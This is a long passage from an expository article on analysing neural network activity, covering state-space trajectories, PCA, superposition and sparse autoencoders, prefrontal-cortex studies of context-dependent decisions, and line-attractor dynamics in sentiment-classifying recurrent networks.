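# Population-dynamics analysis of neural networks: from a few task variables to thousands of superposed features

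## State spaces, features and superposition

Population-dynamics analysis describes a neural network by the joint activity of its units rather than by the behaviour of each unit. Neuroscientists developed it for simultaneous recordings from many brain cells. Researchers later applied it to artificial networks, where they can record every unit and also read the weights. The analyst treats the activity of the whole population at one moment as a single point, follows that point as the network performs a task, and tries to explain the computation from the shape of the path. This method suits a network that performs one small task. Large language models perform many tasks, and researchers who study their internals mostly use a different vocabulary of features and sparse dictionaries. Anyone who hopes to audit a large model by its internal activity needs to know both vocabularies and where their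 assumptions conflict.

### Activity as a point, computation as a path

The state space of a network with N units has one axis for each unit, so the N activity values at one moment define a single point. As time passes, the point moves and traces a trajectory. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state has two variables, position and velocity. Plotting one against the other turns each swing into a closed loop. The law of motion determines how the state changes at every point of the plane. Drawing these changes as arrows shows what the pendulum would do from any starting state. For neurons, spike counts in short windows (10 milliseconds, for example) replace position and velocity, and the wiring of the circuit determines the arrows.

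A network of two units can show a computation in this form. Suppose that at each step both units take the average of their two previous values, and unit 1 also adds the current input. The network starts at (0, 0). An input of 1 moves the state to (1, 0), and at the next step, with no input, it moves to (0.5, 0.5) and stays there. Another input of 1 moves it to (1.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 1). An input of −1 brings it back through (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The two activities always add up to the running total of the inputs.

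The activity looks irregular when each unit is viewed separately, with unit 1 jumping and then falling while unit 2 lags behind. The pattern is simpler in the state space, where each input moves the state off the diagonal and the next step returns it to the diagonal, further up or down. Every point on the diagonal is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant (here at zero). A line of fixed points that attracts nearby states is called a line attractor, and it can store one number. An observer needs only the direction (1, 1) to read that number from the state.

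### Principal component analysis

Real populations have hundreds or thousands of axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to look for a few that matter. It finds the direction along which the recorded states spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises

(1/T) Σₜ (v · (hₜ − h̄))²

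where hₜ is the state at step t and h̄ is the mean of the T recorded states. The maximum is the variance along v, written λ₁, which is also the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The later components have variances λ₂, λ₃ and so on, and the share of the total that the first few λ's make up is the share of variance they keep. (The participation ratio condenses the whole list of λ's into one count of dimensions; intrinsic dimension instead counts the coordinates needed locally on a possibly curved set of states.)

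A few components suffice when a task has few variables. Suppose only a stimulus s and a context c vary, and each shifts the activity along its own direction: hₜ ≈ h̄ + sₜa + cₜb. All the states then lie on the plane through h̄ spanned by a and b, and at most two of the λ's differ from zero, whether the network has 50 units or 5,000. In real data, noise adds a little variance in every direction, and a unit that responds to the product of s and c adds a third direction. Still, Vyas and colleagues say that in many brain areas, recordings of 100 neurons can be reduced to ten or twenty dimensions with a loss of about 5% of the variance. They also warn that a plot of the first two or three components leaves out variance that matters, so quantitative work should keep more. The components need not line up with a or b, because PCA ranks directions by variance without using the values of s and c.

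### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network computes its new state from its previous state and the current input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The two-unit counter is one of these. After training, the network applies the same F at every step, so the arrows in the state space stay the same for any given input. The output is usually a linear readout, yₜ = Chₜ. Because the analyst has F itself, a computer can search for its fixed points and approximate F near each one with a matrix, which is far easier to understand. These linear approximations work only near the fixed points. Vyas and colleagues give the example of an oscillator, where the approximations poorly describe motion far from the fixed points.

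Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

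rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

This running sum is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of transformers around it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to one another through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces an example in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

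In a transformer, "trajectory" can mean either the states at one layer over successive tokens or the states at one token over successive layers. Neither path comes from applying a single update function F repeatedly, as a recurrent network's does, because each layer has its own weights and a new token's vector depends, through attention, on the vectors of all earlier tokens.

### Features and superposition

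A task variable is something the experimenter controls or records. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as a passage being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say they are not confident in any definition of a feature. They use a working definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admit that it is slightly circular.

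A representation is linear if every feature has a direction and the activity is a weighted sum of those directions, h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ. The values fᵢ may depend on the text in complicated ways; only the step from values to activity must be linear. Some representations may not fit this scheme. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites days and months, which some language models represent as circles, though researchers disagree about whether the circle is basic or a by-product of simpler features.

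An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than m features in that space, so some of their directions must overlap. Reading out feature 1 by projecting h onto a unit-length w₁ then gives f₁ + Σⱼ fⱼ(w₁ · wⱼ), where the sum over the other features is false signal, called interference. In high dimensions the overlaps can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A recurrent network can also superpose inputs from different times in one state.

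Neurons that respond to unrelated things are often the first hint of superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such responses can also occur without superposition. If two neurons store two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the responses of individual neurons. They also require that one decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

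### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues give the smallest useful example, a network trained to compress five numbers into two and then reconstruct them. The hidden state is h = Wx, where x holds the five feature values and the columns of W are the feature directions. The output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and b is a learned bias. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

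When the features are always on, the two most important each get their own axis and the other three are not represented, much as in PCA. When each feature is off 80% of the time, four are represented, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, all five are represented, arranged as a pentagon. The pentagon is regular if the five features are equally important and each is on 5% of the time.

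Feature directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 or 144 degrees apart, so the dot products of unit vectors are about 0.31 and −0.81, and the features interfere with one another. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five projections are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A negative bias could also remove the two false values of 0.31, but it would shrink the true signal too, and weak signals would be affected most. The trained networks use a slight negative bias and adjust the vector lengths to compensate.

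When features 1 and 3 are both on, each has a readout of 0.19 before any bias, while feature 2, which is off and lies between them, has a readout of 0.62.

Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. If each of five features is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs. If each is active in 50% of inputs, this rises to 81%.

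Sparsity would not be enough without the ReLU. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues show that the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing another feature lowers the left-hand sum, and overlap raises the right-hand one. Beyond m features the trade never pays. With a ReLU at the output, negative overlap costs nothing as long as one feature is on at a time, and inputs of that kind dominate the loss as features become sparser.

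Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are on, so its share of unexplained variance goes to zero as the features get rarer. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor score from regression, a standard tool in population analysis, is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

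It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the tidy polygons are partly specific to their toy model. Researchers still use the model as a test case because its true features are known, so they can check a method's results against them. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts.

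### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, the feature directions are known because they are the columns of W. In a language model they are unknown, and PCA cannot find them because it returns at most m directions, all perpendicular to each other. When five equally frequent, independent features form a regular pentagon, the variance is the same along every line in the plane, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary.

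A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rests on a different bet, that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. It is a small second network, which researchers train on vectors they have collected from the model under study. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder rebuilds h from a dictionary of directions dᵢ:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

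Training adjusts E, b, c and the dictionary to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Minimizing the squared distance makes the reconstruction accurate. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ (unrelated to the variances in PCA) sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid the penalty by making zᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this loss to train dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Roughly two thirds of the entries were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

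The encoder is deliberately weak. Recovering a long sparse vector from a short one is hard, and stronger iterative methods exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several but returned to a single linear map with a ReLU, partly because it runs on very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. Later designs mostly change how sparsity is enforced. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside large ones and require each dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own.

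Both Anthropic papers call the dictionary entries "features". Shi and colleagues call them "latents", a useful distinction because latents are produced by training the SAE, while features belong to the model. The researcher chooses the number of latents, and one feature may split into several latents, or a specific latent may replace a general one in some contexts (absorption). In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. They also cite SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A latent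 that activates on text about deception is therefore a candidate feature. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change its value and see the behaviour change as the label predicts.

### Few directions or many

A researcher who runs PCA on a recurrent network expects a few directions, shared across the population, to carry nearly everything, and tends to treat the small remaining components as noise. Under superposition, a network has more meaningful directions than axes, so the directions overlap. A feature that is active on one token in ten thousand adds almost nothing to the variance, even if it matters a lot when active. When Elhage and colleagues gave toy networks pairs of features that always occur together and too little room to represent both, the networks kept each pair's principal component and dropped the rest. In a larger toy network, features that occurred together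 had directions nearly perpendicular to one another, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If language models resemble these toy networks, PCA could be sound on the narrow range of inputs that belong to one task and misleading on general text, but this can't be assumed in advance for a model whose features are unknown. Sparse dictionaries have a different limitation. A standard SAE processes each activation vector separately, so it lacks the F and the trajectory that population analysis depends on.

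## Prefrontal recordings with known task variables

Two studies of monkeys became the model for population analysis with known task variables. Both used recordings from prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that monkeys need to switch between rules. Single neurons there often respond to several task variables at once, so describing neurons one at a time explains little. But the experimenters could choose directions in state space using the variables they had controlled or recorded, which PCA can't use.

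### Judging motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a patch of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. In one context the monkey had to judge which way most of the dots moved, and in the other which colour was more common. The shape and colour of a fixation point indicated the context, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Motion had three strengths in each of two directions, and colour had three strengths for each dominant colour, so there were 36 stimuli in each context. The monkeys largely based their answers on the relevant feature and ignored the other.

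A common view, called early selection, was that attention weakens the irrelevant evidence in sensory areas before it reaches prefrontal cortex. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals (each pooling several neurons) in and around the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements. They recorded most units in separate sessions, so the population state is a composite, made by averaging each unit's activity over trials of the same kind and combining the averages as if the units had been active together.

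### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) finds one direction in state space for each task variable. It starts with a separate regression for each unit i, which predicts the unit's firing rate on trial k:

rᵢ(k) = βᵢ,choice choice(k) + βᵢ,motion motion(k) + βᵢ,colour colour(k) + βᵢ,context context(k) + constant

The motion coefficients of all the units form a vector with one entry per unit. This vector is a direction in state space, the pattern of activity that goes with motion. The vectors for the other three variables are formed in the same way.

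These vectors are noisy, so Mante and colleagues ran PCA on the condition averages, kept the first 12 components, and discarded the part of each vector that lay outside them. They then made the four vectors perpendicular, for example by subtracting the part of the motion vector that pointed along the choice vector. Projecting the average activity onto these four axes at each time step gives a trajectory.

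An example with two units shows why this can work. Suppose choice changes their rates by (2, 1) and motion by (1, −2), so both units respond to both variables. If choice and motion are both +1, the rates change by (3, −1). Taking the dot product of this change with (2, 1) and dividing by 5, the squared length of (2, 1), gives (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the value of choice. Doing the same with (1, −2) gives (3 + 2)/5 = 1, the value of motion.

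The method gave stable results on the prefrontal data. When Mante and colleagues split the trials into two halves and ran the analysis on each, the trajectories from one half explained 94% of the variance in those from the other.

In both contexts, the trajectory started near the centre and followed a curved path along the choice axis towards the option the monkey eventually picked. In the motion context, it bowed out along the motion axis, further for stronger motion, and came back close to the choice axis by the time the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues interpreted the bow as the momentary evidence and the progress along the choice axis as the accumulated evidence. The axes pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts, but the trajectories were separated along the context axis.

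Irrelevant evidence also deflected the trajectories. Strong motion in the colour context pushed the state further along the motion axis than medium motion did in the motion context, yet only the medium motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. This is hard to reconcile with early selection. In two other accounts, the input remains, but either the motion direction or the choice direction turns when the context changes, which alters the angle between them. Mante and colleagues rejected both accounts because the measured axes hardly turned. Monkey F's data supported these conclusions for motion but not clearly for colour. Its colour pattern looked much like its choice pattern, and the team could neither accept nor reject early selection for colour.

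### The trained network and its selection vector

If the same input arrives in both contexts and the choice axis does not change, some other mechanism must determine whether the input affects the choice. To find a candidate mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and two context signals. Training required only that a linear readout end each trial at +1 or −1 according to the relevant evidence. The design did not specify how the network should select that evidence.

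The trained network's trajectories resembled the monkeys'. The one clear difference was that the network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, whereas the monkeys' faded before the dots went off. The network could also be used to check TDR, because its true input directions were known from its weights. TDR recovered the motion direction well from trials where motion was irrelevant. Where motion was relevant, the regression vector tilted strongly towards the choice direction, because the network was accumulating motion evidence along that direction.

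With the sensory inputs off, the network had one line of fixed points in the motion context and another in the colour context (the next section explains how to find such points numerically). Each was approximately a line attractor, with a stable state at each end, one for each choice.

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes at each step by roughly a fixed matrix, δₜ₊₁ = Mδₜ. On a line attractor one eigenvalue of M is about 1 and the rest are smaller in size, so displacements along the line persist and all others decay. The persistent direction is the right eigenvector ρ, with Mρ = ρ. Mante and colleagues call the matching left eigenvector s, with sᵀM = sᵀ, the selection vector. If s is scaled so that s · ρ = 1, a brief input i eventually leaves the state displaced by

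(s · i) ρ

This holds because multiplying by M never changes the projection onto s, while every component except the one along ρ decays. An input's lasting effect therefore depends on its overlap with s and can't be reliably judged from its overlap with the line attractor.

A made-up network with two units, x and y, shows how an input's immediate effect along a line of fixed points can be misleading about its lasting effect. Let the update be (x, y) → (x + y, 0) in the motion context and (x, y) → (x − y, 0) in the colour context. The x-axis is a line of fixed points in both. Starting from (0, 0), a motion pulse adds (1, 1) and a colour pulse adds (1, −1), so each first moves the state one unit along the line in either context. In the motion context, the next update takes the state to (2, 0) after a motion pulse and back to (0, 0) after a colour pulse. In the colour context, these results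 are swapped. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context.

Mante and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they gave their trained network one-millisecond pulses. The effect of the relevant pulse grew along the line as the network settled, and the effect of the irrelevant one reversed. My toy network has two update rules, but the trained network needs only one set of weights because the context signal moves the state to another region, where the nonlinear units respond differently, which changes M.

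The line attractor was less essential than the selection vector. A network trained only on strong, noise-free evidence developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and its state soon drifted from there to one choice or the other. Each input's effect was still proportional to its overlap with the selection vector.

### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

All this shows what a network can do, and the resemblance to the monkeys was qualitative. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, went back to the same recordings and fitted dynamical models to them directly:

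hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Buₜ, with firing rates ≈ Chₜ

Here h is a state with far fewer dimensions than there are units, and the fit also estimates the inputs u from the data. In one class of models, the recurrent dynamics A could change with context while the input directions B were fixed, as in the trained network. In the other, A was fixed and B could change.

The two classes predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model in which neither A nor B could change did much worse, so context must change at least one of them, but the data didn't show which. Both classes also reproduced the TDR trajectories, including the near-constant motion and colour signals that had seemed to rule out a change in the inputs. In the changing-input models for monkey A, the irrelevant input was only about 38% weaker for motion and 22% weaker for colour, and the input directions for motion and colour evidence rotated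 by about 33 and 25 degrees. Mante and colleagues had noticed some weakening in 2013 and judged it too small to explain the behaviour, but in these models it was enough when combined with the small rotation.

Suppose an input has 3 units of activity perpendicular to the selection vector and 1 unit along it. Removing the 1 unit along the vector shortens the input by about 5% and turns it by about 18 degrees. The input would look almost unchanged on a plot, but it would no longer affect the choice.

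A little evidence counts against the changing-input account. Mante and colleagues mention recordings from monkey A in which firing rates in area MT, which processes visual motion, did not change consistently between contexts. They didn't publish those data, though, and the input could also change on its way from MT to prefrontal cortex. Disturbing the circuit might be a better test. In simulations, a brief pulse of relevant input persisted for a while in the changing-dynamics models but began to decay immediately in the changing-input models.

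The trained network doesn't fully reproduce the monkey's prefrontal dynamics under either account. The models fitted to the monkey recordings needed several input dimensions for each kind of evidence, and they accumulated the relevant evidence in two phases, first along fast-decaying, rotating directions and later along slowly decaying ones. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues repeated their analysis on activity from a trained network, the inputs were mostly one-dimensional and the two phases were absent.

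Pagan and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, start from the rule that an input moves the state along the choice axis by s · i. For the task to work, this product must be larger when the input is relevant. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, take up their framework and write the difference between the contexts as

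Δ(i · s) = Δi · s̄ + ī · Δs

where Δ is the relevant context minus the irrelevant one and a bar is the average of the two. The term Δi · s̄ is input modulation and ī · Δs is selection vector modulation. A real circuit could use some of each.

Zhang and colleagues then asked how complicated the wiring must be for each. They built networks with N neurons whose recurrent weights have the form

J = (m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)/N

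Each term takes a weighted sum of the activity, with weights n, and feeds it back along the direction m. With a single term, only one sum returns to the network, and activity that leaves this sum unchanged dies out. The selection vector is then n₁ in every context, so the network can only use input modulation. Trained single-term networks still solved the task, and TDR still clearly showed the irrelevant input in their activity. Seeing an irrelevant input in a TDR plot is therefore not evidence against input modulation, which undercuts the 2013 paper's main argument.

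Selection vector modulation needs more terms. Zhang and colleagues built a three-term network, with one extra term for each sensory input. Its input directions stayed constant and only the selection vector changed. With several terms, one sum can feed into another, and context can strengthen or weaken that intermediate step. Experimenters should therefore look for extra dimensions that an input passes through before it reaches the choice. Zhang and colleagues derive signatures of these dimensions for single neurons and for the population, and argue for tasks that deliver evidence in separate pulses, as Pagan and colleagues did by playing clicks to rats.

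Counting dimensions alone won't settle the matter. Aoi, Mante and Pillow had already found that prefrontal cortex uses several dimensions for context and for decisions (*Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, 2020). Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' best changing-input model had 18 dimensions, slightly more than its rival's 16.

### Splitting the activity by task variable

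TDR displays four of those dimensions. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) measured how much of the activity it leaves out, using a different task. A monkey felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies between 10 and 34 Hz, so with two possible decisions there were 12 conditions. The recordings covered 832 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys.

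Two TDR components, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, together explained 22% of the variance in the average firing rates. The first six principal components explained 69%, but most of them mixed stimulus, decision and time. The comparison is a little unfair to TDR because it sets two components against six. TDR also doesn't try to capture activity that varies over time but not across conditions. A preprint of the work, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014), attributed about 90% of the signal variance in the vibration task to such activity.

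Demixed PCA (dPCA) aims to keep the variance and separate the variables as well. It begins by splitting each neuron's activity, measured from its overall mean, into parts:

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise

The time part is the average over all conditions at each moment. The stimulus part is the average for each stimulus at each moment, minus the time part, and the decision part is the average for each decision at each moment, minus the time part. The interaction is what remains of the condition averages after subtracting these three parts, and the noise is the difference between each trial and its condition average.

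Suppose that at one moment a neuron fires at 10 and 14 spikes per second for stimulus 1 with decisions 1 and 2, and at 12 and 20 for stimulus 2. The average is 14. The stimulus shifts the rate by −2 or +2, and the decision shifts it by −3 or +3. For stimulus 2 with decision 2, adding these shifts to the average gives 14 + 2 + 3 = 19, but the actual rate is 20, so the interaction is +1. If every condition has the same number of trials, the parts are uncorrelated across the data and their variances add up to the total.

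PCA looks for a matrix D that minimises ‖X − DᵀDX‖². D compresses the activity to a few numbers, and its transpose expands them again along the same axes. The loss for dPCA is

L = Σ ‖X_part − F_part D_part X‖²

where the sum runs over time, stimulus, decision and interaction. Each decoder D_part reads from the full, mixed activity, but its encoder F_part has to reconstruct only one part. Kobak and colleagues show that each term of the loss splits in two:

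‖X_part − FDX_part‖² + ‖FD(X − X_part)‖²

The left-hand term is the variance that the components miss, so minimizing it favors compression. The right-hand term is what leaks in from the other variables and from noise, so minimizing it favors demixing.

These two demands can require different axes. Suppose the stimulus moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 0) and time moves it along (1, 1). A decoder unaffected by time must be perpendicular to (1, 1), and the decoder (1, −1) meets this condition and returns the stimulus value exactly. To rebuild the stimulus part of the activity, though, that value must be multiplied by (1, 0). PCA uses the same unit-length axis for both steps. Choosing (1, −1)/√2 would lose half of the stimulus variance, and choosing (1, 0) would make the decoded value depend on time as well as the stimulus.

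The decoder can cancel the overlap here only because the stimulus direction is not a linear combination of the other directions. Three variables in a plane can't all meet that condition, and neither can the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, so linear decoders can't remove all the interference between them.

Reduced-rank regression minimizes each term of the loss exactly. The analyst first finds the unrestricted matrix A = X_part Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ that best predicts the part from the full activity. PCA on the prediction AX then gives the leading directions U, and the solution is F = U and D = UᵀA. In practice, Kobak and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

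On the vibration data, dPCA kept almost as much variance as PCA with the same number of components. Kobak and colleagues scored each component by the largest share of its variance that belonged to any one part, so a perfectly demixed component scores 1. The first 15 components averaged 0.98 for dPCA and 0.76 for PCA, and single neurons averaged 0.55. dPCA also found several stimulus components, which together showed that the direction for the remembered frequency rotated during the three-second delay. The original TDR can't show this rotation because it uses one fixed axis per variable.

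dPCA describes the activity more completely than TDR, but it doesn't model the dynamics. It has no update rule and no selection vector, so a better variance score wouldn't be enough to choose between the two mechanisms for the dots task.

Its components also depend on the analyst's choice of variables. In another of the paper's datasets, monkeys saw two squares in turn and reported whether they had appeared in the same place. The analysis listed only the first square's position and the decision as variables, and it found strong interaction components between them. These components represented the second square's position, though they could be mistaken for a more elaborate combination of stimulus and decision. The second position follows from the two listed variables because it was the same as the first on match trials and the opposite on the others.

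The method also needs trials for every combination of the variables. Kobak and colleagues had to leave pure odours out of one rat dataset because the rats almost never made mistakes on them. They needed about 100 neurons for three variables, including time, and expect to need more neurons as variables are added, because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no variables would make more than a million conditions. If a variable is left off the list, its effects can appear in any part of the decomposition it correlates with.

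## Sentiment classifiers that store a running total

Mante and colleagues knew the variables in their task because they had designed it. Nobody has listed the variables in a restaurant review, which may discuss the food, parking or service in any order and at any length. The dataset records only whether the writer liked the place. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether the methods that had worked on small laboratory tasks would also explain networks that read this kind of text.

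They trained four kinds of recurrent network to label text as positive or negative. One was a plain ("vanilla") network. The other three (the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN) have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state to keep at each step. They trained each kind separately on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The paper's main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

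The activity of that LSTM is hard to interpret when plotted unit by unit, but PCA on all the states it visited during 1,000 test reviews captures about 90% of the variance in the first two or three components. The states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions. As the trained network reads a review, its state starts near the middle of the PCA plot and drifts towards one end if the review is positive and the other if it is negative. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" push the state in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly move it.

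This looks like a line attractor, but a plot of visited states can't confirm it. The effect of each word might fade quickly, and the state might move only because new words keep arriving. So the analyst has to check what the state does when no words arrive.

### Finding the fixed points

With zero input, a network in state h moves next to F(h, 0). Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how far it moves with

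q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. At a fixed point, q is zero. To find one, a computer starts from some state, works out how q would change if each entry of h changed slightly, moves h a little in the direction that lowers q, and repeats. This is the same kind of optimisation that trains a network, except that the weights stay constant and the state changes. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, traces the procedure to a 2013 paper by Sussillo and Barak, where the tasks included storing bits and generating sine waves.

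Each search finds at most one point, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran many, starting from states the network had visited while reading. They kept the results with q below 10⁻⁸, which left about 500 points for each architecture. In a network of 256 units, that threshold allows the state to move by at most 0.0016 in one step, so the points are approximately fixed, and some may drift very slowly. The points lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the readout weights. A state could therefore rest almost anywhere along the curve, and its position determined the prediction.

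Because the searches started from visited states, they provide little information about regions that ordinary reviews never reach. They also assumed zero input, whereas a network reading a review receives a new word at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried linearising around the average word vector instead, which made no difference, but that average was very close to zero anyway. For other networks, the calculation has to include the input. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that takes several internal steps per image while its memory keeps changing. The paper computes a new fixed point for each step and finds that the state lags the moving fixed point by about one step.

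### Memory measured in tokens

The linear approximation from Mante and colleagues' network also works here, with an extra term for x, the vector of the incoming word. If Δh is the displacement of the state from a nearby fixed point, then approximately

Δhₜ = J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

Both matrices consist of derivatives of F at the fixed point. J_rec is the matrix called M in the previous section, and J_inp gives the effect of a small change in the input. If k more tokens follow a word, its contribution to the final state is J_recᵏ J_inp x. The power is legitimate because a recurrent network applies the same map at every step, which is also how *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) characterises these networks when it cites the sentiment result. In terms of the eigenvectors of J_rec, the contribution is

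Σₐ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ · J_inp x) rₐ

Each term is one mode. Its left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of the word's push enters the mode, as the selection vector did for the one lasting mode in Mante and colleagues' network. Its right eigenvector rₐ gives the direction of the effect, and its eigenvalue λₐ determines how much of the effect remains after each further token.

An eigenvalue is easier to interpret as a memory time:

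τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

After τ tokens, a decaying mode retains about 37% of its initial size. τ is 1.4 tokens for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99, and about 1,000 for 0.999.

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a τ of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had about 100, and all the others were faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. If each word counts as one token, the slowest mode retains 84% of the first word's contribution at the end of an average review. A mode with a τ of 100 retains 17%, and one with a τ of 10 retains almost nothing. Therefore, only a few directions out of hundreds can carry evidence from the start of a review to the end.

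The word "great" enters the network as a vector x, and its immediate effect on the state is J_inp x. In an example with made-up numbers, the dot product of this effect with ℓ₁, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, is 0.8, and its dot product with the left eigenvector of a fast mode (τ = 3) is 0.6. Ten tokens later, the slow component is still 0.79, while the fast one has decayed to 0.02. The remaining effect is a displacement along r₁, the right eigenvector of the slow mode. In the trained networks, r₁ pointed along the line of fixed points, so "great" would leave the state at a neighbouring fixed point nearer the positive end. "Awful" would move the state in the opposite direction.

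Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the dot product with ℓ₁ for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. All along the line of fixed points, it was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words. Since λ₁ is close to 1, the words' contributions add up almost regardless of when each word arrives, so the network is, to a good approximation, counting positive and negative words.

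If so, a model that can only count words should do nearly as well, and it does. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB it scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks.

The linear description has an error of around 10% over a single step, and these errors accumulate over many steps until the predicted trajectory diverges from the real one. As a result, the linearised LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the linearised version did poorly because of the accumulated error, not because linear models are too weak for the task.

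The same mechanism appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. This consistency is impressive, but all these networks were trained to answer the same yes-or-no question.

### Words that change other words

A network that only counts words would get "not bad" wrong. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that shuffling the words of the Yelp reviews lowered a trained GRU's accuracy by about 4%, bringing it close to that of the bag-of-words model. The GRU was evidently using word order in a way that the line attractor did not explain.

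The first experiment used a toy language with known correct answers. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" flipped the sign of the next four. A network trained to report the running total again developed a line attractor. "Good" and "bad" moved the state along the line, but "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. J_inp differs there, so the same next word pushes the state differently. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", exactly the number of words each modifier affects.

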